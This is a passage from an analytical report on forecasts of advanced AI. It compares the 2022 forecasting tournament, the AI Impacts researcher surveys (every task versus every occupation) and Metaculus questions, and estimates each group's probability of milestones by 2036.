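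The experts almost certainly put the probability that AI passes the tests by 2036 above ten percent. For it to be lower, their probability would have to rise by less than 5 points from 2029 to 2036 and then by more than 40 points from 2036 to 2046. They probably put the probability of 15 percent growth by 2036 below ten percent. For it to be higher, more than three fifths of their probability for the whole period from 2022 to 2070 would have to fall in the first 14 years.

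The experts' probability of labor replacement by 2036 is harder to estimate. It would reach ten percent if they placed two fifths of their 25 percent between 2022 and 2036, as people who expected AI to pass the four tests by 2046 might well have done. Their 16 percent for Bostrom's judgment is also weak evidence, since only 12 to 15 experts answered that question and the figure would be lower if the curve rose more slowly at first.

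### Tests by 2060, but no replacement of labor by 2070

The superforecasters gave AI an even chance of passing the four tests by 2060. Extending the line from that point toward the end of their interval gives about 58 percent by 2070, more than four times the 13 percent they gave labor-replacing AGI by then. If replacing all labor requires a system that could pass the tests, these figures imply less than a one-in-four chance of labor-replacing AGI by 2070 even if AI has passed the tests by then.

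Such a belief is coherent, because a system that converses, answers questions, writes programs and learns a video game might still be too expensive to replace workers, or unable to do physical jobs.

However, some of the teams' own arguments make the gap more surprising. One team pointed out that probably nobody would build a system for exactly these four tasks, so the tests might not be passed until a much more capable system did so as a by-product. Another noted that researchers might lose interest in Montezuma's Revenge and choose a different game. Both arguments imply that the tests are harder than they look and would be passed later, which should have brought their forecast closer to the one for AGI.

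Forecasts for AGI also varied with how the question defined it. Interpolating between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2070, about three times the 13 percent for AGI as the survey defined it. Bostrom might accept a system that could not replace every worker. One team supported its forecast of his judgment with Karnofsky's estimates, including more than ten percent by 2036, although Hadshar notes that the passage was incorrectly tagged as an argument for lower forecasts. Karnofsky's 2036 estimate was for AI that speeds up science, but the team used it as evidence about what Bostrom would call AGI.

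The difference may also come partly from who answered. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters gave dates for the tests, while 78 took the survey. Hadshar found that the median date among those who did both was still 2060, but the 13 percent is the median of all 78. About 17 people must have dated the tests to 2060 or earlier, and about 20 gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50 percent chance. In principle, all 17 could be among those 20, in which case the people who were optimistic about the tests were also optimistic about AGI.

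That would require a remarkably high share of optimists among those who answered the question about the tests. Another result suggests that who responded mattered little for superforecasters. Both the tournament and the survey included a question on growth above 15 percent by 2100. The median probability was 2.75 percent among the 34 superforecasters who answered in the tournament and 3 percent among the 78 in the survey. These 34 may not be the same people who dated the tests, so the comparison is not conclusive.

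Timing is a poor explanation for the lower survey answers, because ChatGPT appeared early in the survey period and an impressive new system should have raised them. The lack of rewards could have mattered more, since it gave respondents less reason to think carefully or check their answers against each other.

Some respondents seem to have answered carelessly. The survey asked whether they agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. About 38 percent of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, although only 26 percent had given AGI by 2070 at least an even chance. Among experts, the figures were 61 and 36 percent. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps. Either some people agreed with a statement they thought more likely false than true, or they had a looser idea of AGI in mind than the written definition.

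Even the rewarded forecasts contain inconsistencies. One team recorded an argument for a 100 percent probability of Bostrom's affirmation by 2050, but also named a catastrophe unrelated to AI that could prevent it.

The wording probably accounts for most of the gap between the forecasts for the tests and for labor replacement, because the two milestones have different requirements for cost, physical work and breadth. The answers cannot show how much of the rest comes from different respondents and how much from haste.

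When the survey asked superforecasters directly about transformative AI, they gave it a 3.8 percent chance by 2070. The institute got about 35 percent by putting their predictions of computer prices, training spending and improvements in algorithms into Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when developers could afford the computing power for transformative AI. This still wider gap is easier to explain, because the model also needs an estimate of how much computing power such AI requires, and the institute kept Cotra's. Superforecasters could therefore supply some of the inputs without accepting the result.

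### More growth by 2070 than by 2100

In the survey, superforecasters gave growth above 15 percent a 3.8 percent chance by 2070 but 3 percent by 2100. The experts' medians also fell, from 16 to 10 percent, as did the AI specialists', from 15 to 5 percent. These answers are logically inconsistent, because any year of fast growth before 2070 is also before 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower.

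A change in respondents does not easily explain the reversal, because the same number answered for both dates (78 superforecasters, 58 experts and 23 AI specialists). The growth threshold was also the same, but the label differed. The 2070 question was about "transformative AI", which the survey then defined by growth, while the 2100 question was about growth alone. Some respondents may have answered the 2070 question from their general impression of transformative AI and paid little attention to the definition.

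The medians don't show how many people gave a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070, and a single person could have caused the reversal. Suppose 11 of the 23 AI specialists gave 5 percent or less for both dates, 11 gave 15 percent or more for both, and one gave 15 percent for 2070 but 5 percent for 2100. The medians would then be 15 and 5 percent. But this requires a gap in the middle of the answers, and the superforecasters' medians show the same reversal, which suggests that more than one person was responsible.

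The question without the label is the better guide for forecasting growth, and experts gave considerably lower probabilities when answering it. If they gave growth above 15 percent a 10 percent chance by 2100, their probability for 2036 can be at most 10 percent, and spreading the chance evenly over the 78 years from 2022 gives about 2 percent. The far smaller group of experts who answered the same question during the tournament had a higher median, 19 percent.

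### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The tournament's answers record what informed people believed before or just after ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI.

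Four of those questions concerned AI performance. Three were about benchmarks: MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for knowledge across many subjects and QuALITY for understanding long texts. The other was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?*, the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes were:

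| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some of the superforecasters' predictions about inputs to Cotra's model had proved wrong even earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the price of computing was already outside their 90 percent interval by the time of publication, and that their forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was also wrong. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that its later expert panel has also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

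The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with any particular view of long-term risk, so the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that it is little help so far in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

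The misses are most relevant to the four tests, two of which also involve answering questions and solving programming problems. Forecasters who underestimated progress on such benchmarks in 2022 probably underestimated progress on the tests too, and a small increase would bring the superforecasters' 7 percent by 2036 to 10 percent. Their 1 percent for growth would have to rise tenfold to reach that level, and benchmark scores are much weaker evidence about how fast an economy can grow. The question about Bostrom will be scored for 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that he will have affirmed AGI by then, and AI specialists gave 9 percent.

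## The surveys of AI researchers: every task against every occupation

The 2022 tournament relied on fewer than 200 people, while a separate series of surveys has reached thousands of AI researchers. Katja Grace led these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on their method from AI Impacts, the research group behind them. She and her colleagues ask when machines will outperform people at everything, once in terms of tasks and once in terms of occupations.

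The surveys go to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. The 2023 survey expanded from two venues to six, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that this team changed many of the questions, so the follow-up's dates are not directly comparable.

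### Two questions and four sets of answers

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other question defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can "accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that all occupations are fully automatable, so that somebody could build machines "to carry out the task" in each of them. Both definitions exclude anything at which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

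The second definition even calls an occupation a "task". Machines that can do every task should therefore manage every occupation, yet every survey has put FAOL later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues give these years for the first three:

| Survey | Answers on HLMI | 10% chance | 50% chance | Answers on FAOL | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 97 | 2036 | 2138 |
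| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The probability of HLMI by 2036 was above ten percent in each survey. The probability of FAOL by 2036 was ten percent in the 2016 survey, well below ten percent in 2022, and just below ten percent in 2023. Some of this change may be chance, since only 97 people answered in 2016. Even with 774 answers, the difference between 2036 and 2037 means little.

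The difference between the milestones is much larger. Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results and found a 20 percent chance of HLMI by 2031. A straight line from there to 50 percent in 2047 gives about 29 percent by 2036, so the same population of researchers considered "every task" roughly three times as probable by then as "every occupation".

### Two samples from one population

No participant answered both questions. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, some were asked about HLMI and others about FAOL. The survey software assigned the questions at random, so each group is a fair sample of everyone who took part.

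No individual researcher gave HLMI 29 percent and FAOL just under ten, so that pair of answers should not be attributed to a typical researcher, and the results do not show that any individual holds contradictory beliefs about the two milestones. In the tournament, by contrast, some superforecasters almost certainly contradicted themselves about growth by 2070 and by 2100. In the 2023 survey, 196 people did contradict themselves in a different way, by giving probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

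Because respondents were randomly assigned to a question, the two groups differed only by chance, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap of roughly 70 years or more in three surveys in a row. The gap must come from the questions or their context. If respondents had seen both questions, they might have noticed the conflict and adjusted one answer to fit the other, which would have hidden the effect.

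### Testing the explanations

Any explanation has to account for the size of the gap. FAOL is about a third as likely as HLMI by 2036. Adamczewski's figures imply a similar ratio for 2047, by which time the probability of HLMI is 50 percent. FAOL doesn't reach 20 percent until 2051, which implies about 17 percent by 2047.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference may explain part of the gap between the 29 percent probability for HLMI by 2036 and the 10 percent for FAOL, but hardly most of it. If the two milestones were the same event, the probability of FAOL would have to be at least the probability of HLMI assuming no disruption, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disruption. That chance could then be at most 10/29, or about a third. Few researchers can have thought that a war or some other disaster had at least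 about a two-in-three chance of derailing science within 13 years.

Some respondents may have forecast when machines would actually replace workers, although the question concerned only feasibility. If everyone had added the same delay for adoption, the FAOL curve would be the HLMI curve moved later by that many years. Instead, the delay grows from 10 years at a probability of 10 percent to 20 years at 20 percent and 69 years at 50 percent, which could happen if respondents expected adoption to take very different lengths of time. If only some respondents misread the question, they would have to make up about two thirds of the group to bring the probability by 2036 down from 29 percent to 10, even if all of them gave FAOL no chance by then.

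**Physical work.** Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of hands-on work when they imagine occupations but not when they imagine tasks. The FAOL group's answers to another question count against this explanation. When asked for an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often named one in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare, much of which is physical, came third (56), ahead of management and the arts. The survey also asked about 39 tasks, and respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to wire a new house by 2040, which is 76 years before the median for FAOL.

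**The size of a task.** A respondent might think of a task as something short and well defined, such as translating a text or writing a program, and of an occupation as years of open-ended work with changing goals. Such a respondent could expect machines to do "every task" and still fail as managers or scientists. Read literally, "every task" includes long projects too, because running a laboratory for ten years is also a task. But the explanation fits the answers about the last occupations, since research and management consist largely of long projects that are hard to specify in advance.

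The FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of one of the last jobs to become automatable, so they had a particularly difficult job in mind when they estimated the date for all jobs. No such sequence preceded the HLMI question.

The forecasts for individual tasks support this last explanation. The hardest of the 39 was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing this within 27 years, or by 2050, which is three years later than the median for HLMI. If mathematicians' work counts, HLMI includes this task, so HLMI should not come first. People seem to give later dates when they consider a concrete difficulty. The evidence is not strong, because only around 250 people considered each task and some respondents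 may not count solving a problem that has been open for decades among the tasks of human workers.

If thinking about specific jobs does push forecasts later, the FAOL answers may be more considered, and the HLMI forecast may be too early. Respondents may also give too much weight to a difficult example, which would make the FAOL dates too late. To find out, AI Impacts could ask a random half of respondents about FAOL first. It has instead kept the questions almost identical from year to year, which makes changes in opinion easier to measure but leaves the cause of the gap unresolved.

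### Nearly every task

Another possibility is that people who read "every task" think of nearly every task, which could make their forecasts much earlier. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked when AI would be able to automate different shares of paid human tasks. The median respondent gave an even chance of reaching 90 percent within 25 years, or by 2043, and an even chance of reaching 99 percent within 50 years, or by 2068.

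This comparison avoids the weaknesses of the one between HLMI and FAOL, because both versions of the question concern tasks, and automating 99 percent of tasks entails automating 90 percent. The probability of automating 90 percent of tasks by 2036 was almost certainly above ten percent, since otherwise it would have had to rise by more than 40 points in the following seven years. For 99 percent of tasks, an even chance in 2068 is consistent with a probability above or below ten percent in 2036.

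Respondents to the 2016 survey forecast HLMI, which requires all tasks, for 2061, seven years before the 2018 respondents expected 99 percent of tasks. The surveys had different respondents, and the two teams combined answers differently, so the mismatch proves little. Still, it is consistent with respondents to the HLMI question not thinking hard about the last one percent.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

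Grace and colleagues also ask their questions in two forms. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half receive three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give a probability for each. Someone with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either form.

In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked to name years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI at a median of 17 years away (about 2040), while those who were asked for probabilities put it at 34 years (about 2057). Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random and given the same definition, so the form of the question alone caused the 17-year gap. Earlier surveys showed an effect in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which form gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight both equally.

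The effect may arise partly because asking for the year when the chance reaches 90 percent presupposes that there is such a year. Some respondents rejected that assumption and wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues replaced with 100 million years. The effect cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the group asked about each milestone included people who received each form of the question.

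The form of the question could, however, determine whether the forecast for FAOL by 2036 is above ten percent. The combined forecast, which gives both forms equal weight, is just below ten percent. If asking for probabilities produces later dates for FAOL, as it does for HLMI, the forecast from people who named years was probably above ten percent and the forecast from people who gave probabilities was below it.

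Even larger framing effects occur with less familiar subjects. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of a catastrophe that threatens humanity. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million between versions of the question, and were much lower when it included examples of other improbable events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, which may protect them somewhat from these effects.

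### How three answers become a curve

To turn each person's three answers into a curve, Grace and colleagues use the gamma family. Its curves start at zero, rise toward 100 percent and have two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Let F(t) be a person's probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and suppose the person gave the probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub> for the periods t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and t<sub>3</sub>. The best curve is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

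(F(t<sub>1</sub>) − p<sub>1</sub>)² + (F(t<sub>2</sub>) − p<sub>2</sub>)² + (F(t<sub>3</sub>) − p<sub>3</sub>)²

With two adjustable numbers and three points, the curve usually misses some of the answers slightly. The combined forecast for any year is the mean of all the individual curves in that year:

(F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)) / n

The published dates are the years in which this mean passes 10 and 50 percent.

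This method makes the ten percent years more dependable than the medians. In 2023, the ten percent year for FAOL was 14 years away, well within the periods that respondents considered. The median was 93 years away, but half of the respondents gave no estimates for dates more than 50 years away. Beyond that point, their curves come from the gamma formula, which always climbs toward 100 percent, even if a respondent thinks the milestone may never happen.

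Averaging also lets a minority determine the early part of the curve. If one respondent in ten were certain of FAOL by 2036 and everyone else gave it no chance, the mean would be ten percent. Skeptics hold down the later part, so in Adamczewski's recalculation the mean probability of FAOL does not reach 80 percent until 2843.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers about tasks and occupations, fit more flexible curves and take the median respondent's probability in each year. This gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. If the probability rose evenly from late 2023 to 2048, it would be slightly above ten percent by the end of 2036, or below ten percent if it rose slowly at first. Pooling makes sense if the two questions describe the same event, but otherwise the result is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski also found that other writers have reported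 the HLMI result far more widely than the FAOL result, so many readers have seen only the earlier dates.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

Grace and colleagues also asked about a kind of impact milestone, an explosive improvement in technology worldwide. Assuming HLMI exists, the median respondent gave this a 20 percent chance within two years and 80 percent within 30 years. These medians were the same in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the forecast for HLMI moved by more than a decade.

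HLMI must arrive by 2034 to leave two years for the improvement to follow by 2036. Linear interpolation between Adamczewski's 2031 figure and the 2047 median gives about a 26 percent chance of that, and 0.26 × 0.20 is about 5 percent. The total should be higher, perhaps close to ten percent, because HLMI that arrived in the 2020s would have had longer to take effect. The researchers' forecast for HLMI by 2036 is far above the ten percent line, but their forecast for its most dramatic consequence is probably not.

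### The answers from December 2024

The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Sarma and colleagues, writing a few months earlier, therefore treated the 2023 results as the most recent. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median for HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042 and the median for FAOL from 2116 to 2098. The gap between them shrank from 69 years to 56, and the survey team still could not fully explain it.

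The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues the team samples from. All the answers predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026.

The new medians do not show whether researchers now give FAOL at least a ten percent chance by 2036, but the 2023 forecast reached ten percent only a year later, in 2037. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for FAOL moved 26 years later and the ten percent year moved 14 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved 48 and 13 years earlier. Both times, the ten percent year moved at least a quarter as far as the median. If it did so again, the median's latest shift of 18 years would bring the ten percent year to about 2032 or earlier.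 It may not have, because the two dates can move in opposite directions: FAOL's median was 22 years earlier in 2023 than in 2016, while its ten percent year was one year later. Still, researchers in late 2024 probably gave both milestones at least a ten percent chance by 2036, with "every task" still expected well before "every occupation".

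## Metaculus: weakly general, general and transformative AI

Metaculus participants can change their forecasts at any time, so the site's dates for advanced AI can reflect events since the latest survey of researchers. The site has separate questions for the first weakly general AI, the first general AI and transformative AI. By October 2026, about 1,800 people had made forecasts on the weakly general AI question and about 1,900 on the general AI question.

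### From many forecasts to one date

For a question about a date, each participant uses sliders to spread probability over the possible years. Metaculus merges these curves into one community forecast, giving recent entries more weight than old ones. It publishes the lower quartile, median and upper quartile, which are the dates by which the community gives the event a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance. Participants earn points for accuracy, but they may have to wait a long time for them. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) stays open until 2200 unless it is settled sooner.

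Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI, which could lead them to predict earlier dates than equally skilled forecasters with other interests. It also warns that a good record of forecasting near-term political and economic events may not carry over to an unprecedented technology.

Whether a site reports a mean or a median also affects the date. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small prediction market, copies the Metaculus criteria for general AI and had an expected year of 2036 in April 2026. A month earlier, the Metaculus median for the same criteria was August 2032. An expected year is a mean, and a few very late dates make a mean later without moving the median, so forecasters on the two sites may disagree by less than the gap between these dates.

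### Weakly general AI

This question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the same criteria then defined AGI itself. The word "weakly" was added later. Cotra was discussing these criteria when she called the Metaculus definition weaker than her own, and the question's median was then 2035.

One system has to meet four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy:

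- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that pose as people.
- It scores at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd problems, which depend on what a pronoun refers to. (If a book does not fit in a bag because "it" is too small, what is too small?)
- It does as well as the 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. It works from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
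- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The mathematics is no longer hard for AI. The 75th percentile was a score of 600 in 2016, and by July 2025 AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The obstacle is the limit on training data. Leading models are trained on a large part of the internet, which probably contains far more than ten SAT exams, and their developers seldom disclose what they used. A newer model could easily be better at mathematics but further from meeting this criterion, because it was trained on more text.

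The best models can probably solve Winograd problems too, since they now manage much harder language tasks. Someone would still have to run a suitable version of the test and publish the score for the same system that passes the other tests.

The Turing test poses more practical problems. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, so a developer or an outside group would have to organize something comparable. Judges could also identify most commercial chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because the chatbot would refuse in a way that few people would. Passing reliably would probably require a system trained to pose as a human, and a company that sells AI for office work has little reason to build one.

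The Atari game tests learning speed, and a program built only to play it would not count. The question requires a "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialized programs. But many AI products now consist of a language model that calls other programs, and it is unclear how much outside help a unified system may use.

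A confident, credible statement by the developers that their system can meet the criteria is enough for the question to resolve, even without a public demonstration of all four abilities. If people dispute that claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The milestone's date is the day somebody first described the system and its capabilities in public, even if the vote takes place much later.

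### The first general AI

The second question has harder tests, which only some humans need to be able to pass. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, and *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post that quotes an older version, between them give these criteria for a single unified system:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
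- Equipped with suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for humans, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90 percent on MMLU, the collection of questions from many academic subjects.
- It solves at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, counting only one chosen answer to each.

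The older version also required at least 75 percent in every MMLU subject. That requirement was gone by February 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, so forecasts made before and after the change are not strictly about the same milestone.

MMLU is unlikely to delay the date. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 88.7 percent, and much stronger models have followed. APPS is harder to judge. A system based on GPT-4 scored only 22 percent, but many developers have since moved to other coding benchmarks, so a low published score may be out of date. Also, if more than a tenth of the interview problems in APPS had faulty solutions or tests, even a perfect programmer could miss the 90 percent threshold.

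A single demonstration is enough to meet the Turing test requirement if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. Someone must still build a system that poses as a person, and two hours of hostile questions make that harder.

The model car test is the most likely cause of a long delay in resolving the question. One successful assembly would be enough, but somebody would have to connect a leading AI model to capable robot hands, give it the kit and publish the result. The same system must also pass the other three tests. A company could automate most remote office work and have no reason to try this. The question would then stay open for years after an event that many people would call AGI, and its resolution date would depend partly on progress in robot hands.

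The 2022 forecasting tournament changed this definition. It kept the long Turing test and the questions on expertise and programming but replaced the robot requirement with the game Montezuma's Revenge. 80,000 Hours treats the tournament as if it had used the original definition. The tournament's milestone should be easier in that it requires no physical work, yet its superforecasters gave much later dates than Metaculus gives now. Part of that difference is probably due to timing, since they answered before ChatGPT was released.

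### Passing the tests without reaching the milestone

The criteria also omit long projects, which is one reason 80,000 Hours finds them too loose. The adversarial conversation lasts two hours, and the Atari test allows 100 hours of practice, but on a single fixed task.

It is also unclear how many participants forecast the written criteria rather than a general idea of AGI. A person who expects AI to take over office work in 2029 but nobody to attempt the model car task until 2035 should enter 2035. If that person enters 2029, the community forecast mixes two milestones.

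Suppose a company reports a nearly perfect score on a test of general intelligence, but its model relied on extra software the company wrote for the test. People might still disagree about whether passing the test amounts to general intelligence, and about whether the software is part of the system. The word "unified" on Metaculus raises a problem much like the second one.

Metaculus avoids the second dispute by resolving each question when a system meets the listed criteria, whether or not anybody considers the system AGI. A high score on a benchmark outside the two lists of criteria therefore does not by itself bring either question closer to resolution. Metaculus forecasters expect the best score on one such benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, to reach 96.5 percent before 2027, but their median date for weakly general AI is September 2027.

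### Transformative AI

The third question, Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), concerns AI's effects. Longterm Wiki paraphrases the milestone as AI that can compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years. On that reading, the milestone resembles Karnofsky's PASTA, because a system could qualify without assembling a car or posing as a human. But someone would have to judge how long the same progress would have taken without AI.

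This question had 169 forecasters in February 2026, far fewer than the 1,900 who answered about general AI. The two groups may differ in outlook, because Metaculus doesn't put both questions to the same set of people as the tournament's follow-up survey did.

### Probabilities by the end of 2036

The table gives the most recent forecasts with quartiles. It includes a fourth question, on when world output will first exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. For general AI, it also gives the forecast Metaculus showed in June 2026, because that is closer in time to the forecasts for the last two milestones.

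| Milestone | Forecast from | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Oct 2026 | Sep 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 | over 75% |
| First general AI | Oct 2026 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | about 75% |
| First general AI | Jun 2026 | Mar 2029 | Feb 2033 | Jun 2041 | about 62% |
| Transformative AI | late 2025 | Jun 2030 | Nov 2039 | Jan 2060 | about 42% |
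| Output up 30% | Feb 2026 | Aug 2038 | Oct 2059 | 2134 | 10 to 25% |

The figures of 62 and 42 percent are linear interpolations between the neighboring dates. By February 2026 the median for transformative AI had moved to May 2040. If the lower quartile did not change, the probability of transformative AI is still about 42 percent.

The community's probability of 30 percent growth by the end of 2036 must be below 25 percent, because it does not reach that level until August 2038. It is very probably above ten percent, since otherwise it would have to rise by more than 15 points in the following 20 months.

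A claim of "at least ten percent by 2036" agrees with the Metaculus forecasts for all four milestones, though only narrowly for growth if most of its probability falls late. A claim of "at least 50 percent by 2036" agrees with the forecasts for weakly general and general AI but not for transformative AI.

The forecasts for general and transformative AI differ mostly in their later dates. Between the June 2026 forecast for general AI and the one for transformative AI, the dates for a 25 percent chance are about 15 months apart, while those for a 75 percent chance are almost 19 years apart. Forecasters who expect general AI very soon seem to expect a transformation at nearly the same time. The wide gap at 75 percent comes from forecasters who think that AI may pass the tests but change the world slowly, or that both milestones may be far away.

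In October 2026, the community's lower quartile for weakly general AI was September 23, which meant a 25 percent chance that the milestone had been reached by a date already past. This can make sense because the milestone is dated to the first public description of a system, and judges might later rule that a system already in use meets the criteria. Some of that probability may also come from old forecasts that people have not updated.

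### How the dates have moved

In 2020, the median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The medians have since moved much closer, though they have sometimes moved later. The first row of the table below comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the second from a copy in Longterm Wiki, and the others from Metaculus' own question lists.

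| Forecast from | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between June and October 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved almost ten months earlier, and the median date for general AI moved more than two years earlier. Since February 2025, however, the date for weakly general AI has barely moved, so the milestone is closer mainly because 20 months have passed.

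The median forecast for transformative AI moved later during 2025, from June 2037 in Metaculus' copy from July to February 2039 in another copy from that year and November 2039 by late 2025. The probability by the end of 2036 fell from about 49 to 42 percent. The forecasts for the other two milestones also moved later between 2025 and the middle of 2026, so this drift does not mean that forecasters saw a weaker connection between passing tests and transforming the world. The February 2026 median predates the sharp shift toward earlier dates for general AI, and the forecast for transformative AI may have moved since.

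### From AGI to a jump in world output

Metaculus also asks how many years will separate AGI from the first year in which world output is 25 percent higher than in every previous year. In February 2026, the median in Longterm Wiki's copy was 4.07 years after AGI, and the quartiles were 1.24 years before AGI and 16.4 years after it. Only 66 people had answered. The median had been 4.16 years in July 2025 and 3.52 years in a copy from later in 2025.

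The lower quartile is negative, so the community gives at least a 25 percent chance that the jump comes before AGI. This is easier to understand if AGI means passing a fixed list of tests than if it means any system capable of transforming the economy, because AI workers could be widespread in the economy before one of them builds the model car.

Economists expect a much weaker link between AI and growth, and other Metaculus forecasts are less dramatic than the four-year delay suggests. Metaculus forecasters put the world's average annual growth five years after AGI at 7.4 percent, with quartiles of 3.4 and 11.6 percent. If the average covers all five years, this forecast is compatible with the four-year delay, since one year at 25 percent and four at 3 percent average 7.4 percent. If it covers only the fifth year, an economy that had just grown by 25 percent would have to slow abruptly.

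The same list includes a forecast that 39.7 percent of the US population will have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60 percent in recent years. The 28 people who answered apparently expect AGI to replace a large share of workers, but not all. AGI as they understand it is therefore a less demanding milestone than the replacement of human labor in the 2022 tournament's survey.

### Do the answers fit together?

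*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* found an apparent contradiction between forecasts. At the time, the median dates were April 2026 for weakly general AI and January 2031 for general AI, a gap of 57 months. But a third question, on the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, had a median of only 25.8. According to the post, that question defines its later milestone the same way as the general AI question, despite the word "superintelligent". The post could not establish which definition of weak AGI the third question uses. A stricter definition would make the interval start later and so shorten it.

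The different labels do not explain the discrepancy. If people had a more powerful system in mind when they answered the third question, they should have given a longer wait, but they gave a shorter one.

One reply to the post argued that the medians need not match even if the same people answered all three questions and each of them was consistent. Suppose that there are only three forecasters:

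| Forecaster | Weakly general AI | General AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2028 | 2 years |
| B | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| C | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years |
| Median | 2027 | 2032 | 2 years |

In this invented example, the median dates are five years apart but the median wait is two years, even though nobody has made a mistake. The discrepancy in the published medians is about the same size, so it does not prove that forecasters contradicted themselves.

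Other replies gave less flattering explanations. The forecasters on each question may be different people with different ideas about AI, and some may not know about the other questions or may forget to update all of their answers. This is plausible because only 357 people had answered the question about the wait by October 2026. Another suggestion was that too few motivated participants look for mismatches and correct them. That is a weakness of a site that rewards accuracy with points, since nobody can make money by betting on one question against another.

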